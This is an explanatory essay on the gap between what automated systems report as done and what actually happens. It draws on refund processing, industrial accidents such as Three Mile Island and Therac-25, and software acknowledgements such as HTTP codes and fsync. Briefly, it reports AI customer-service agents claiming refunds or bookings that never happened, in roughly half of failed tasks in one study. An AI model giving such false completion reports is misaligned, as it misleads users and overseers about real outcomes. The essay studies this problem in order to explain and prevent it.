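# The execution gap: user intent, success signals and real outcomes in automated systems

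## From a request to its result

The execution gap is the difference between what a user wants an automated system to do, what the system signals as done, and what is true in the world afterwards. Systems indicate that work is finished through success signals, such as a lamp on a control panel, a status code from a server, a line in a log or a written message. Each signal comes from one point between the request and its result, so it looks the same whether or not something goes wrong after that point. Engineers met this problem in industrial plants and computer networks long before AI systems began to carry out tasks and report on them.

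*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) gives an everyday example: an airline's AI customer-service system writes "refund of $686 processed to your card" when the airline's database has no record of a refund. Because card refunds are slow anyway, the passenger has no reason to complain for a week or more.

### The links in the chain

Seven links connect the passenger's wish to the money:

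1. What the user wants, which is to have $686 back and be able to spend it.
2. The request, meaning the words the passenger types.
3. The command, an instruction in the form that a payment system takes, with an amount, a currency and a reference to the original payment.
4. Acceptance, when the payment company replies that it has the command.
5. Execution, when the company checks the command and passes it to the card network, which passes it to the passenger's bank.
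6. The change of state, when the bank credits $686 to an account.
7. The outcome for the user, who sees the money and can use it.

Each link depends on the ones before it, so if one is missing, the later ones will be too. For example, if the airline's database has no refund, the customer won't receive a payment. But the presence of one link doesn't guarantee that the later ones will follow.

When a merchant sends a refund command to the payment company Adyen, the immediate reply has the status "received". According to Adyen's *Refund*, a guide for merchants, a later message contains a field named "success". The value "true" means that the command passed Adyen's checks (for instance, that the merchant's balance covers the refund) and that Adyen sent the command to the card network. The refund usually then goes through, but in rare cases the network rejects it, sometimes days later, or the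 money comes back because the shopper's bank account is no longer valid. The money can take up to 40 business days to arrive.

Stripe, a competitor, reports success at a later step. A table in Stripe's *Refund bank transfer payments* gives a refund the status "succeeded" when Stripe expects it to arrive in the customer's bank, but further down, the same page applies the status to a refund that has been "successfully paid out to the customer". If the account number contains a typo, the receiving bank can return the money, and the refund then changes from "succeeded" to "requires_action".

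Money can reach the right bank without reaching the customer. If a card has expired or the customer has cancelled it, the issuing bank handles the refund and usually credits the replacement card, according to Stripe's *Refund and cancel payments*. Canada's financial consumer agency, FCAC (2026), imposed a C$4.25 million penalty on the Royal Bank of Canada for leaving certain credits on deactivated card accounts instead of moving them to customers' new ones. The failure affected 227,947 accounts, and the bank transferred and refunded more than C$22.4 million. According to FCAC's *Summary of proceeding #5*, the problem arose from the way the bank replaced card accounts after customers reported fraud, and the inaccurate statements dated from 2001 to 2024. If merchants' refunds were among those credits, the merchants' records would have correctly shown them as paid.

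A request can also succeed without the user being told. The Banking Ombudsman Scheme's *Bank failed to tell customer about refund decision* (2025) describes a New Zealand customer whose bank refunded $200 of fraudulent purchases on 16 December 2024 but never told him. When he asked at a branch in March, staff could see that the bank had closed the case but not how it had ended.

### Two differences inside the word "done"

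Someone who asks whether a task is done may be asking whether the signal matches the state, such as whether a refund shown by the system was actually made. They may also be asking whether the request matched the intent. For example, a passenger may want refunds for two tickets but write "please refund my ticket". The airline refunds one ticket and reports one refund, and the bank credits one refund. Every signal is accurate, but the passenger still doesn't have the money for the second ticket.

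The remedies also differ. Checking the bank account immediately exposes a false refund message, but comparing the account with a badly worded request does not reveal the problem, because the two agree.

Sometimes a single instruction produces both failures. A control-engineering textbook chapter, Pearson's *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control*, retells a story about a new employee at a nitroglycerin factory who was told to "keep that reading below 300°". The supervisor later found the batch dangerously hot and the employee holding the thermometer under a cold tap. The order mentioned only the reading, although the supervisor wanted to control the temperature of the batch.

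A result can also miss the written criterion and still serve the user. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, the AI company Anthropic's article on testing agents, mentions a flight-booking test in which the company's Opus 4.5 model found a loophole in the airline's policy. The model failed the test as written, but its solution was better for the user.

### Open and closed loops

In control engineering, Pearson describes a controller as open-loop if it computes its next action without using a measurement of the output it controls. In a closed loop, a sensor measures the output and the controller uses the measurement. Caltech's course materials describe a closed-loop system as one whose connections form a cycle, and call the loop open when something breaks that cycle.

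The textbook's example is a car's cruise control set to 65 mph. Each degree of throttle adds 10 mph, and each 1% of uphill slope takes away 5. An open-loop controller simply divides the desired speed by ten and sets the throttle to 6.5 degrees. On a flat road the car does 65. On a 1% slope it does 60, and nothing in the controller registers the missing 5 mph. The closed-loop version reads the speedometer and sets the throttle to ten times the difference between desired and measured speed, which gives

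speed = (100 × desired speed − 5 × slope) / 101.

The same slope now slows the car by about 0.05 mph. On the flat, the car settles at 64.4 mph rather than 65, but designers can correct for that by setting the target slightly higher.

Feedback only controls what the sensor measures, though. A thermostat near a lit fireplace will keep its own corner at 68°F while someone in the study is cold. One of the textbook's authors had this happen at home after new ovens were installed against the other side of the thermostat's wall. A feedback loop can thus control the change of state in the chain without measuring the outcome for the user.

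A success signal may provide no feedback about the result. For example, a lamp that lights when an operator sends a command carries no information from the machinery. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, describe the same problem in software. They separate the effect channel, by which an action changes the world, from the response channel, by which the sender learns about it. They write one action as (*a*, *r*, *S*, *S′*), where *a* is the action, *r* is the response, and *S* and *S′* are the states of the world before and after. Software that relies on *r* alone assumes that the response accurately reflects the change from *S* to *S′*. The alternative is to test a postcondition, a statement about *S′* that must be true if the action had its intended effect. Their postcondition for an invoice requires that the row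 exists and has the right invoice number and amount, because a check for existence alone would accept a half-written record.

### Norman's two gulfs

*Direct Manipulation Interfaces* (Hutchins, Hollan and Norman, 1985) named two gulfs between a person and a machine, the gulf of execution and the gulf of evaluation. *Cognitive Engineering* (Norman, 1986) explained what it takes to cross them. Norman defines a goal as the state a person wishes to achieve. People think of goals in their own terms, while the machine has physical controls and states.

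The gulf of execution runs from a person's goal to the machine. To cross it, the person forms an intention, works out a sequence of actions and performs them using the controls the machine offers. The gulf of evaluation runs from the machine back to the goal. To cross that one, the person has to perceive what the machine displays, interpret it and compare it with what they wanted. Hutchins and colleagues give the example of an operator who wants to control how fast the water in a tank rises, but has a gauge that shows only the current level. All the information is available, but the operator has to watch the gauge and work out the rate mentally. Displaying the rate would narrow the gulf of evaluation.

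The execution gap differs from Norman's gulf of execution, which ends where the user's action reaches the machine's controls. Most problems with refunds begin after that point. The two concepts overlap somewhat at the start of the chain, because a user who struggles to express a goal in the machine's terms may request something other than what they want.

The gulf of evaluation is closer to the execution gap, because both concern how a person finds out whether they got what they wanted. Norman saw two complications that apply to both. First, a task has outcomes at several levels. Someone who wants a letter to look better may decide to use block paragraphs, and to get them may replace one formatting code with another. Even if the replacement succeeds, the writer needs a new printout to see whether the letter looks better. Second, results can take time to appear. Norman's refrigerator needed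 24 hours to settle after each adjustment, and by then a user may no longer remember what they changed or why.

The gauge on the water tank is accurate, but the operator has difficulty interpreting it. A false refund message takes no work to interpret because it uses terms the passenger knows and includes the amount. The gulf of evaluation can therefore seem very narrow even when an interface misleads its user.

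### When a signal is evidence

A signal is evidence for a state only if it is more likely to appear when the system has reached that state than when it has not. The ratio of the two probabilities, called the likelihood ratio, measures how strong the evidence is.

Take a valve that closes 99 times in 100 when an operator sends the command, and a lamp that follows the command. In a million attempts the valve closes 990,000 times and sticks 10,000 times, and the lamp looks the same every time. The likelihood ratio is 1. An operator who looks at the lamp still faces a 1 in 100 chance of a stuck valve, just as before looking. (A lamp of this kind misled the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979.)

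If the operator now has a position sensor that shows "closed" for 99.9% of closed valves and 1% of stuck ones, then over the same million attempts it shows "closed" for 989,010 valves that closed and 100 that stuck. The chance that a valve showing "closed" is stuck is therefore 100 in 989,110, or about 1 in 10,000. A quicker way to get this result is to multiply the prior odds that the valve closed, 99 to 1, by the likelihood ratio of 99.9, which gives roughly 9,890 to 1. The sensor does not show "closed" in the other 10,890 attempts, and in 9,900 of those, about 91%, the valve is stuck.

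The sensor's error rate on stuck valves matters more here than its error rate on closed ones. If it recognised only 95% of closed valves, there would be many more false alarms, but a "closed" reading would still be wrong only about 1 time in 9,400. If it showed "closed" for 10% of stuck valves instead of 1%, that reading would be wrong about 1 time in 990. Anyone deciding whether to trust a success signal therefore needs to know how often it appears after a failure.

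Whether a success signal is good evidence depends on the kind of failure. Adyen's "true" is good evidence that the merchant had enough money in its balance, because a command that fails this check produces "false". It gives no information about whether the shopper's bank account is still valid if nobody has tried to pay into it yet. Collecting more signals doesn't help if one event triggers them all. For example, an email sent automatically whenever a refund's status changes to "succeeded" adds no evidence beyond the status itself.

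### Agents and their closing messages

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by calling tools in a loop. A tool might be a web search, a database update or a payment command. The harness is the ordinary software around the model that runs the tool calls and controls when the task ends. The transcript is the record of every message, tool call and result in one run.

Anthropic distinguishes the transcript from the outcome, which it defines as the final state of the environment. An agent can end its transcript with "Your flight has been booked" whether or not the database contains a reservation. Anthropic's sample test for a refund task checks for a refund entry with the status "processed". This is much better than reading the agent's message, and in a simulated shop there may be nothing else to check. With a real payment, the money can still fail to reach the intended recipient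 after such an entry exists, as the Stripe and Royal Bank cases show.

The likelihood test also applies to the agent's closing message, which is a success signal. Advani found that agents in simulated airline and retail service claimed success after about half of the tasks they failed. If an agent does this and also claims success after every task it completes, the likelihood ratio is 2. For a task that fails 1 time in 100, the message then lowers the chance of failure to about 1 in 200, compared with 1 in 10,000 for the valve's position sensor.

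## Indicators that misled the operators of physical systems

Industrial accidents provide some of the best evidence on the execution gap, because investigators can often work out what the operators saw and what the machinery was doing at the same time. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the reactor's manufacturer had installed a temporary data recorder for the start-up and never removed it, and the recorder preserved a large amount of information about the accident.

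### Three Mile Island: a lamp that followed the command

Water under high pressure cooled the second reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania. The pressure, regulated by a tank called the pressurizer, kept the water from boiling. A relief valve on top of the pressurizer opened when the pressure rose too high and was designed to close once it dropped. If the relief valve stuck open, the operators could stop the leak by closing the block valve, which was in the same line.

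Early on 28 March 1979 a fault at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, probably in its water-purifying equipment, set off a chain of events that raised the reactor's pressure. The relief valve opened, as designed. When the pressure fell, the control system signalled the valve to close and the lamp in the control room changed to indicate that it had, but the valve stayed open. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found later that year that the lamp showed only that the signal had been sent. The operators relied on the lamp, and the reactor lost coolant through the open valve for more than two hours.

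Emergency pumps started automatically and pushed in 1,000 gallons of water a minute, but the operators cut the flow to less than 100. They had learned to keep the water in the pressurizer at a set level, and when it rose they feared that the whole system was filling with water. In fact, the open valve had let the pressure drop so far that water was boiling elsewhere in the system, and the steam was pushing water up into the pressurizer. The gauge correctly showed the level in the pressurizer, but the operators used it to judge how much water the reactor held, which no instrument measured directly. The commission concluded that the pumps would have prevented damage to the core, even with the valve stuck open, if the operators had left them alone.

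Much of the core stood above the water for long periods. The commission estimated that the metal cladding failed on around 90% of the fuel rods. It put the total cost at between $1 billion and $1.86 billion if the utility could repair the plant. Only 13 to 17 curies of radioactive iodine reached the outside, compared with 7.5 million that stayed in the cooling system.

The same relief valve had stuck open about a year earlier, and the President's Commission found that the plant added the indicator light after that incident. The light took its input from the signal to close the valve, so it could not show a repeat of the failure that had prompted it. A quality review might have caught this, but federal rules required such reviews only for "safety-related" equipment, and the relief valve was not classified that way.

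### Why the other readings did not correct the lamp

At Three Mile Island, a pipe carried away whatever the relief valve let out, so a hot pipe suggested an open valve. The pipe had been hot for weeks before the accident. The utility's procedure required operators to close the block valve when the temperature in the pipe passed 130°F, but they had left it open even though the temperature was well above that. If they had followed the procedure, the block valve would already have been shut on the morning of the accident, and no coolant would have drained out when the relief valve stuck open.

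Because the utility had left the pipe hot, operators had seen high temperatures every day for weeks and could learn little from another high reading. They also lacked adequate information about how hot the pipe should be after the valve had opened normally, so they had no figure for telling whether it was still cooling down or had coolant running through it.

The combination of falling pressure and a rising pressurizer level was another clue, and people elsewhere in the industry had already recognised it. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which had a reactor from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. The operators there also misread the rising level and interfered with the emergency pumps. But they closed the block valve after about 20 minutes, and the reactor was running at only 9% of full power, so the incident did no serious harm. An engineer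 at Babcock & Wilcox warned afterwards that operators needed more precise instructions, but the warning never reached Three Mile Island. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a power company, raised a similar concern in April 1978, and Babcock & Wilcox took nine months to answer him.

Relief valves at Babcock & Wilcox plants had stuck open nine times by then, but the company had not told its customers or the trainees on its courses. Because the lamp was uninformative, the operators at Three Mile Island had to rely on their sense of how often such valves stuck, and they had good reason to think it hardly ever happened.

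The control room made other evidence hard to gather. More than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, and operators could not silence the unimportant ones. A shift supervisor testified that at least 52 alarms were lit even on ordinary days. Some of the key indicators were on the back of the control panel, several instruments went off scale, and the printer that logged the alarms ran more than an hour behind events and at one point jammed. Operators also testified that a maintenance tag covered one of the lights for the emergency feedwater valves. Those valves were closed when they should have been open, so the tag kept operators from seeing a correct indicator.

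Other investigations blamed operator error because the accident would have been minor if the operators had kept the emergency cooling on. The President's Commission agreed that this was true but thought it did not address the fundamental causes. The commission's view is more convincing. Throttling the pumps was a mistake, but operators at Davis-Besse had made much the same one eighteen months earlier, and a different crew with the same training and panel might well have made it again.

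### What the regulator accepted as direct indication

After the accident, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) drew up a plan of changes for all reactors. According to the NRC's *Task II.D*, item II.D.3 called on reactor operators and applicants for operating licences to provide position indication in the control room for the relief and safety valves. NUREG-0737, the 1980 document that set out the details, allowed either a reliable device that detects the valve's position or a reliable indication of flow in the discharge pipe. A lamp wired to the closing signal satisfies neither condition. NUREG-0737 also called for an alarm. If the indicator did not meet the standard for safety equipment, the plant needed a backup method of determining the valve's position, and its emergency procedures had to discuss that method.

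A position detector shows where the valve is, while a flow detector shows whether coolant is escaping, which is what the operators need to know. A valve with debris in its seat could still leak when it is closed far enough for a position switch to register it as shut. But if several valves discharge into one pipe, a flow reading alone will not identify the faulty one.

The US power industry's research institute, EPRI, evaluated acoustic sensors that detect flow by sound. Technicians attach these sensors, which are similar to microphones, to the outside of a valve or to nearby piping. Steam rushing through an open valve is much louder than the background noise around a tightly shut one. The operator still infers the valve's state from a sound, so even this "direct" indication depends on the sensor's operating conditions. Some other valve types, such as swing check valves, have no external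 stem for a sensor to track, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Plants have used sound to follow the moving parts inside, but a thick valve body can interfere, as at the Pilgrim plant in Massachusetts, where the metal was more than four inches thick.

### Texas City: a level gauge above its range

A real sensor can also mislead if the process moves outside the range that engineers designed and calibrated the sensor for. On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City restarted a 170-foot distillation tower after maintenance. They pumped flammable liquid into it for over three hours without letting any out, and the tower overflowed. The liquid shot out of a vent stack and formed a vapour cloud, which exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180.

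The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) reconstructed the actual level in the tower and compared it with the level transmitter's readings. The figures below come from the timeline in the CSB's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007).

| Time | Transmitter reading | Level implied by the reading | Actual level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night shift, when filling stopped | 99% | 8.95 ft | 13.3 ft |
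| 11:16 a.m. | 93% | 8.65 ft | 67 ft |
| 11:50 a.m. | 88% | 8.4 ft | 98 ft |
| 12:42 p.m. | 80% | 8.0 ft | 140 ft |
| 1:04 p.m. | 78% | 7.9 ft | 158 ft |

The paired readings and implied levels all fit one formula:

implied level in feet = 4 + 0.05 × reading in per cent.

The level transmitter read 0% at 4 feet and 100% at 9 feet, so it covered only about 3% of the 170-foot tower's height. When the night shift stopped filling the tower at a reading of 99%, the liquid was already above 9 feet.

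The reading then fell as the tower filled. The transmitter measured the upward push of the liquid on a body hanging in it. While the liquid covered only part of the body, a higher level meant a stronger push. Once the body was completely under the surface, the push depended only on the liquid's density. The operators lit the first burners at 9:55 a.m., and as the liquid warmed, it became less dense and the reading drifted down. According to the Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP*, the CSB also found that the transmitter was miscalibrated, with a setting from data sheets that had probably not been updated since 1975.

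The normal level in the tower was 6½ feet, so an operator at the control board saw a reading that was slightly high and falling slowly towards normal, as it would in a successful start-up. If the needle had stayed at 100%, or the display had gone blank above nine feet, the operator would have had a reason to question the reading.

The control room had enough information to show that the gauge was wrong. Liquid was flowing into the tower, and none left the bottom from shortly before 10 a.m. until 12:59 p.m., so the level could not have been falling. To see this, operators had to compare the flow in with the flow out, but the CSB found that the control board did not display the imbalance adequately. The start-up also lacked the additional board operator that a staffing assessment had recommended, and the crew had worked 12-hour shifts for at least 29 days in a row.

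The tower had two high-level alarms. One sounded at 3:09 a.m., when the reading reached 72%, and the reading in the CSB's timeline never fell below that figure again. Crews were used to this because most start-ups of the unit had involved high levels. The other alarm should have sounded at 78% but did not. The tower also had a sight glass for viewing the liquid directly, but the inside of the glass was too dirty to see through.

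Workers had reported problems with both the transmitter and the sight glass before the start-up. Supervisors decided there was too little time to repair the transmitter and planned to do it afterwards. Technicians began testing the critical alarms on 22 March, but a supervisor told them to stop because the unit was starting up. The supervisor then initialled the start-up procedure to show that the tests were complete, so anyone who relied on that form would have trusted the silent alarm.

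The CSB found a similar weakness in how BP's managers judged the whole refinery. They relied on its very low rate of personal injuries, but such a rate mostly reflects slips, trips and falls, and it can stay low until the day of an explosion. The industry has since adopted separate indicators for process safety, according to the CSB's digest *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion*. By March 2025 the agency had closed 25 of its 26 recommendations. The digest also repeats a warning from the CSB's later investigation of a refinery in Toledo, Ohio, which cites overflowing vessels as an example of a recurring failure.

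### Therac-25: a dose display during an overdose

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled machine for treating cancer with radiation, made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). It gave six people massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. Leveson points out in *Medical Devices* that no official body ever investigated the accidents, so information about how AECL developed the software is only partial. The standard account is *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993), which was assembled from public documents.

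The machine could treat patients with X-rays or with an electron beam. On 21 March 1986 an operator at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, prepared to give a man 180 rads of electrons. She typed "x" for X-ray out of habit, noticed the mistake, moved the cursor up and changed it to "e". The screen displayed "verified" and then "beam ready", and she started the treatment. The machine stopped almost at once with the message "Malfunction 54". According to the display, it had delivered 6 of the 202 units of radiation she had requested. She pressed "P" to proceed, as she normally did after a pause, and the machine stopped again with the same message and low figure.

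Later simulations suggested that the patient had received 16,500 to 25,000 rads, roughly 90 to 140 times the prescribed dose, in less than a second on a spot about a centimetre across. He died of complications five months later.

"Verified" meant only that the settings the operator had made by hand in the treatment room matched those she had entered at the console. It did not cover how the software had configured the beam. One part of the program set the beam's operating parameters, including the magnets, which took about eight seconds to set. Another part moved the turntable that held the equipment for each mode. If the operator finished entering the prescription and then quickly changed the mode, the turntable moved to the position for the new mode, but the beam kept the settings for the old one. Leveson and Turner found no sign that the software checked whether the two agreed.

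The dose display failed for a reason much like the one at Texas City. The machine measured the dose with ion chambers, which collect the electric charge that radiation frees in a gas. Above a certain intensity, a chamber saturates and its output no longer keeps up with the radiation. *The Operator Interface*, a sidebar to the same article, quotes a memorandum in which the US Food and Drug Administration noted that the program did not warn operators when the chambers were beyond their limits. The operator could not tell whether a displayed 6 meant a dose of six units or saturated chambers.

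The machine did detect that something was wrong. An AECL technician later testified that Malfunction 54 meant a dose either too high or too low, but neither the manual nor the sheet attached to the machine explained this. Because the code didn't specify which and the display indicated too little radiation, it was reasonable to conclude that the patient had received an underdose. Experience also supported this conclusion. According to *The Operator Interface*, the operator in one of the overdose accidents testified that low-dose messages were common and that she had become insensitive to them. At another clinic, a therapist reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days.

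On the day of the accident, the operator had no other source of information about the patient. The patient was behind shielding in a closed room, the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken. He had felt something like an electric shock and was getting up to find help when she pressed "P". Three weeks later, the same fault struck another patient at the same centre. The intercom was working by then, and the operator heard a loud noise and the man moaning, and ran in. He died as well, because the machine had delivered the overdose in a fraction of a second, too fast for the operator to prevent it. This time the centre took the machine out of service immediately, whereas after the first accident it had kept treating patients for the rest of the day.

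The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, then worked with the operator until they could reproduce Malfunction 54 by editing the prescription fast enough. When he first measured the dose, he got about 804 rads and realised that his own ion chamber had saturated. After extending its range, he could tell only that the dose was above 4,000 rads. AECL measured 25,000 rads on its own machine. Hager avoided the operator's error because he knew how saturation affects a reading and had reason to suspect it.

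Leveson and Turner also report that the same programming error blew fuses in an older machine, the Therac-20. The Therac-20 had independent electrical circuits that monitored the beam and prevented it from turning on in the wrong configuration. AECL moved most of this job to software in the Therac-25, so one program both set up the treatment and checked whether the setup was safe.

### The Herald of Free Enterprise: silence as a report

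When a hospital in Yakima, Washington, asked AECL in January 1986 whether its machine could have burned a patient, the company answered that this was impossible, partly because there had "apparently been no other instances" of such damage. There had been at least one, in Hamilton, Ontario, six months earlier. A lack of reports is weak evidence of safety when people who encounter a failure may not recognize it or may not report it. Similarly, in the last minutes at Texas City, the board operator noticed that a drum alarm had not sounded and went back to the wrong remedy.

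On the British ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, the departure routine treated the absence of any reported problem as a sign that the ship was ready to sail. Cars and lorries boarded through large bow doors onto a deck a little above the waterline. On the evening of 6 March 1987, the ferry left Zeebrugge in Belgium for Dover with those doors open. The sea poured in and the ship capsized within minutes. *Flooding and capsize of ro-ro passenger ferry Herald of Free Enterprise*, from the British government's Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB), puts the death toll at 193.

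The assistant bosun should have closed the doors, but he was asleep in his cabin, according to The Maritime Executive's *Remembering the Herald of Free Enterprise*. The chief officer should have made sure that someone closed them before he left the car deck. He did not check and reported nothing to the captain. The captain, David Lewry, was on the bridge. It had no indicator light or alarm for the doors, according to Commercial Motor's *Disaster at sea*.

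The company's standing orders, reproduced in Mr Justice Sheen's official inquiry report, required the heads of the ship's departments to tell the master of anything that would make the ship unready to sail. If he heard nothing by sailing time, he was to assume that it was ready. Lewry, the master, had received no such report when he sailed.

Such a rule works only if someone notices the problem and is free to report it. Here the man who should have closed the doors was asleep, which is why they were open and one reason nobody reported it. On the bridge, silence could mean that the doors were closed or that everyone assumed somebody else had closed them. If the rule had kept the ship at the quay until someone reported the doors closed, the same mistake would have caused a short delay.

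Sheen held both officers responsible. He found Captain Lewry guilty of failing to make sure the doors were shut and suspended his certificate, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge Blames 'Sloppiness' in Ferry Wreck*. Lewry said in his defence that he had used the same system as every previous captain of the ferry and that the company's senior captain had approved it, according to the UK P&I Club's *The Capsizing of the Herald of Free Enterprise*. The standing orders did not mention the bow doors.

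Sheen was harsher about the company. Crews had asked for lights on the bridge to show the position of the doors. The Los Angeles Times' *North Sea Disaster Probe Cites Ferry Line's 'Sloppiness'* quotes a manager's note turning down one such request: "Nice, but don't we pay someone to do this?" The manager treated an instruction as proof that it had been carried out, the same mistake that was built into the lamp at Three Mile Island. The company's ferries had already left port with bow or stern doors open at least five times. Management heard of some of these cases, but the other captains did not hear of them, just as Babcock & Wilcox's customers did not hear of the nine stuck valves. Each captain who sailed without incident could take that as confirmation that the system worked.

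A minister told the House of Lords that the government had followed up Sheen's recommendations with the Merchant Shipping Act 1988 and at least eight further sets of regulations (Hansard, 1990). Ships of this type now have a door indicator or alarm on the bridge. The inquiry also recommended cameras.

### Railway signals that wait for the points

Railways faced the same problem with points, the movable rails that steer a train from one track to another. A signaller in a distant control room cannot see the points, but a train may derail if they are set halfway or hit another train if they are set the wrong way.

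When the signaller requests a route, the interlocking, the equipment that prevents conflicting movements, commands a motor to move the points. Contacts connected to the points' movable rails close only when the rails are locked in the correct position. The closed contacts complete an electrical circuit, and the interlocking lets the signal show "proceed" only while that circuit is live and its other conditions hold, such as a clear track ahead. Software engineers would call this check a read-back before reporting success.

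Unlike the Herald's officers, railways treat silence as a sign of danger. If the points jam, a wire breaks or the power fails, the circuit goes dead and the signal stays red. A dirty contact can therefore hold up trains when the points are safe. Railways accept these delays because letting a train proceed wrongly is much worse than stopping it unnecessarily.

A system that detects the position of equipment still depends on the wiring that carries the detection signal. Early on 15 August 2017, a passenger train left London Waterloo under a proceed signal, and a set of points diverted it into a stationary engineering train. Nobody was hurt. Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (2018), in *Collision at London Waterloo*, traced the accident to uncontrolled wiring in the signalling system. Someone had added the wiring to get round a problem with test equipment during work to expand the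 station, and it was still in place when trains began to run. It caused the system to accept the points as correctly set when they were not. Signal engineers check for this kind of fault by having one person at the track watch the points move while another watches the signalling equipment, to confirm that the indicated position matches the actual one. They have to repeat the check whenever someone has altered the wiring.

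## What an acknowledgement promises in software

Railway engineers can inspect a set of points and compare them with the signalling equipment, but a program that asks another computer to do something can usually check only the reply. This reply, called an acknowledgement, can mean that the other computer has received the request, accepted it or carried it out. Published standards usually define which of these a particular reply means, but many programs treat all three as meaning that the request has been carried out.

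### Status codes on the web

Browsers, apps and most online services communicate through a protocol called HTTP, in which every response carries a three-digit status code. Codes starting with 2 indicate success. *HTTP Semantics*, the Internet Engineering Task Force standard that defines these codes, says that the class as a whole means only that the server received, understood and accepted the request. Some individual codes indicate more than that. For example, 200 means that the request succeeded, and 201 means that it created something new.

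The HTTP status code 202 means that the server has accepted a request but has not finished processing it. The HTTP standard calls this response "intentionally noncommittal". The request may wait for a job that runs once a day, and may be rejected when that job runs. HTTP has no way to send a second status code later, so the program that made the request has to check the outcome itself. The standard recommends that a 202 response point to a page where that program can follow progress. Adyen's "received" status for refunds is the same kind of acknowledgement.

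Clients do not have to know every code. The standard requires a client to treat a code it does not recognise as the first code in its class, so a client that does not know 202 handles it as 200. The client then treats "accepted" as "succeeded", even though both computers have followed the standard.

What a 200 response means also depends on the request. A service whose job is to queue refunds can correctly return 200 as soon as the refund is in the queue.

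### When a mail server accepts a message

Email has a stronger acknowledgement. *SMTP* (Klensin, 2008) is the standard for sending mail between servers. Under it, a receiving server that answers "250 OK" after the sender transmits the text of a message takes full responsibility for delivering the message or passing it on. A later crash does not excuse the server for losing it. If delivery fails after the server has accepted the message, the server must send the author a notice.

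The same "250 OK" means much less after other commands. NOOP asks the server to do nothing except send that reply. VRFY asks whether a mailbox exists, and the standard forbids a server from answering 250 if it has checked only the address's syntax. Code 252 covers addresses that the server has not verified.

A message often passes through several servers, each taking over responsibility for it from the one before. The sender's computer receives only the first "250 OK". If a later server cannot reach the next one, it keeps trying, generally for at least four or five days, so the sender can conclude little from a day without a failure notice. The failure notice can also get lost. Nobody is notified when that happens, because the notice carries an empty return address to prevent two servers from bouncing error messages back and forth endlessly.

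Spam weakened the promise further. Klensin's standard acknowledges that servers may in practice drop mail without telling the sender, but calls this "extremely dangerous" and limits it to messages that are almost certainly fraudulent or otherwise inappropriate. A sender who gets no failure notice therefore can't tell whether the message was delivered or a filter discarded it.

### A database update that changes nothing

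Suppose a shop's program sends its database a command to mark order 10482 as refunded, but a typing error changes the number to 10428, which no order has. The command applies to every row with that number. There are none, so the database correctly changes nothing and reports no error. PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, returns "UPDATE 0", which its manual says is not an error.

A program that checks only for errors will tell the customer about the refund anyway. Checking the row count would have revealed the mistake, but programmers have to know which rows their database counts. PostgreSQL includes rows that already held the new value. MySQL by default counts only rows whose values changed, so a zero can mean either that the order does not exist or that someone had already marked it as refunded. A count of 1 does not prove that the right order was updated, since a different typing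 error could have matched another customer's order.

### A confirmed write that is not on the disk

Disks are slow compared with memory, so when a program writes to a file, the operating system copies the data into memory, marks that page of memory "dirty" and reports success. It saves dirty pages to the disk later, in batches, and then marks them "clean". If the power fails before a page is saved, the new data is lost, even though the operating system reported success.

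Programs that cannot accept this risk use a command called fsync, which makes the operating system save a file's dirty pages before it replies. When a user commits a change, PostgreSQL records it in a log, calls fsync on the log and then confirms the change to the user. From time to time it also copies accumulated changes into the main table files, calls fsync on each file and deletes the log entries it no longer needs. If the computer crashes, PostgreSQL rebuilds the tables from the log.

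In March 2018 Craig Ringer, a PostgreSQL developer, reported that a user's data had become corrupted after a storage error. Ringer (2018), in *PostgreSQL's handling of fsync() errors is unsafe and risks data loss*, explained that PostgreSQL had contributed to the damage by retrying fsync after it failed. The sequence on Linux went like this:

1. PostgreSQL wrote changes to a table file and called fsync.
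2. The disk failed to store a block. Linux reported the error, but it also marked the page clean.
3. PostgreSQL called fsync again.
4. Linux found no dirty pages to save and reported success.
5. PostgreSQL deleted the log entries, which held the only good copy of the change.

Ringer argued, as quoted in a reply by his fellow developer Tom Lane (2018), that a successful fsync meant the writes since the last fsync had reached the disk, while PostgreSQL was written as if it covered everything "since the last SUCCESSFUL fsync". Lane first responded "Surely you jest" to the proposal that the database should shut itself down after a failed fsync.

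The developers also soon found that even the first error could disappear. PostgreSQL runs as several processes, and one of them, the checkpointer, is responsible for calling fsync on the table files. It often has to open a file first. *PostgreSQL's fsync() surprise* (Corbet, 2018) explains that Linux did not show the checkpointer any error from before it opened the file. If Linux had tried and failed to save a page in the background, the checkpointer could then open the file, call fsync and get a success on its first attempt.

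Linux developers marked failed pages clean because keeping them could use up all the memory while Linux waited for a device that would never return. By far the most common cause of a write error is someone pulling out a USB stick too early. PostgreSQL's developers were still angry, and one called the behaviour "100% unreasonable". But under POSIX, the standard that defines fsync, a failed call means only that the data isn't guaranteed to have been saved. The standard doesn't specify what a second call should do. PostgreSQL's developers had relied on a natural reading of fsync for 20 years, but nobody had promised them that it was right. OpenBSD and NetBSD could also fail to report write errors, while FreeBSD had kept failed pages dirty since 1999.

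Linux later changed its error reporting so that a process that opens the file afterwards normally still sees the first error. According to the PostgreSQL wiki's *Fsync Errors*, retrying remained unsafe because Linux reports each error only once and still does not keep the page dirty. PostgreSQL's developers adopted Ringer's proposal and added the change to older versions back to 9.4. The database now stops as soon as fsync fails, then restarts and repeats the work from the log. MySQL and MongoDB developers made similar changes.

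### What happened when researchers made the disk fail

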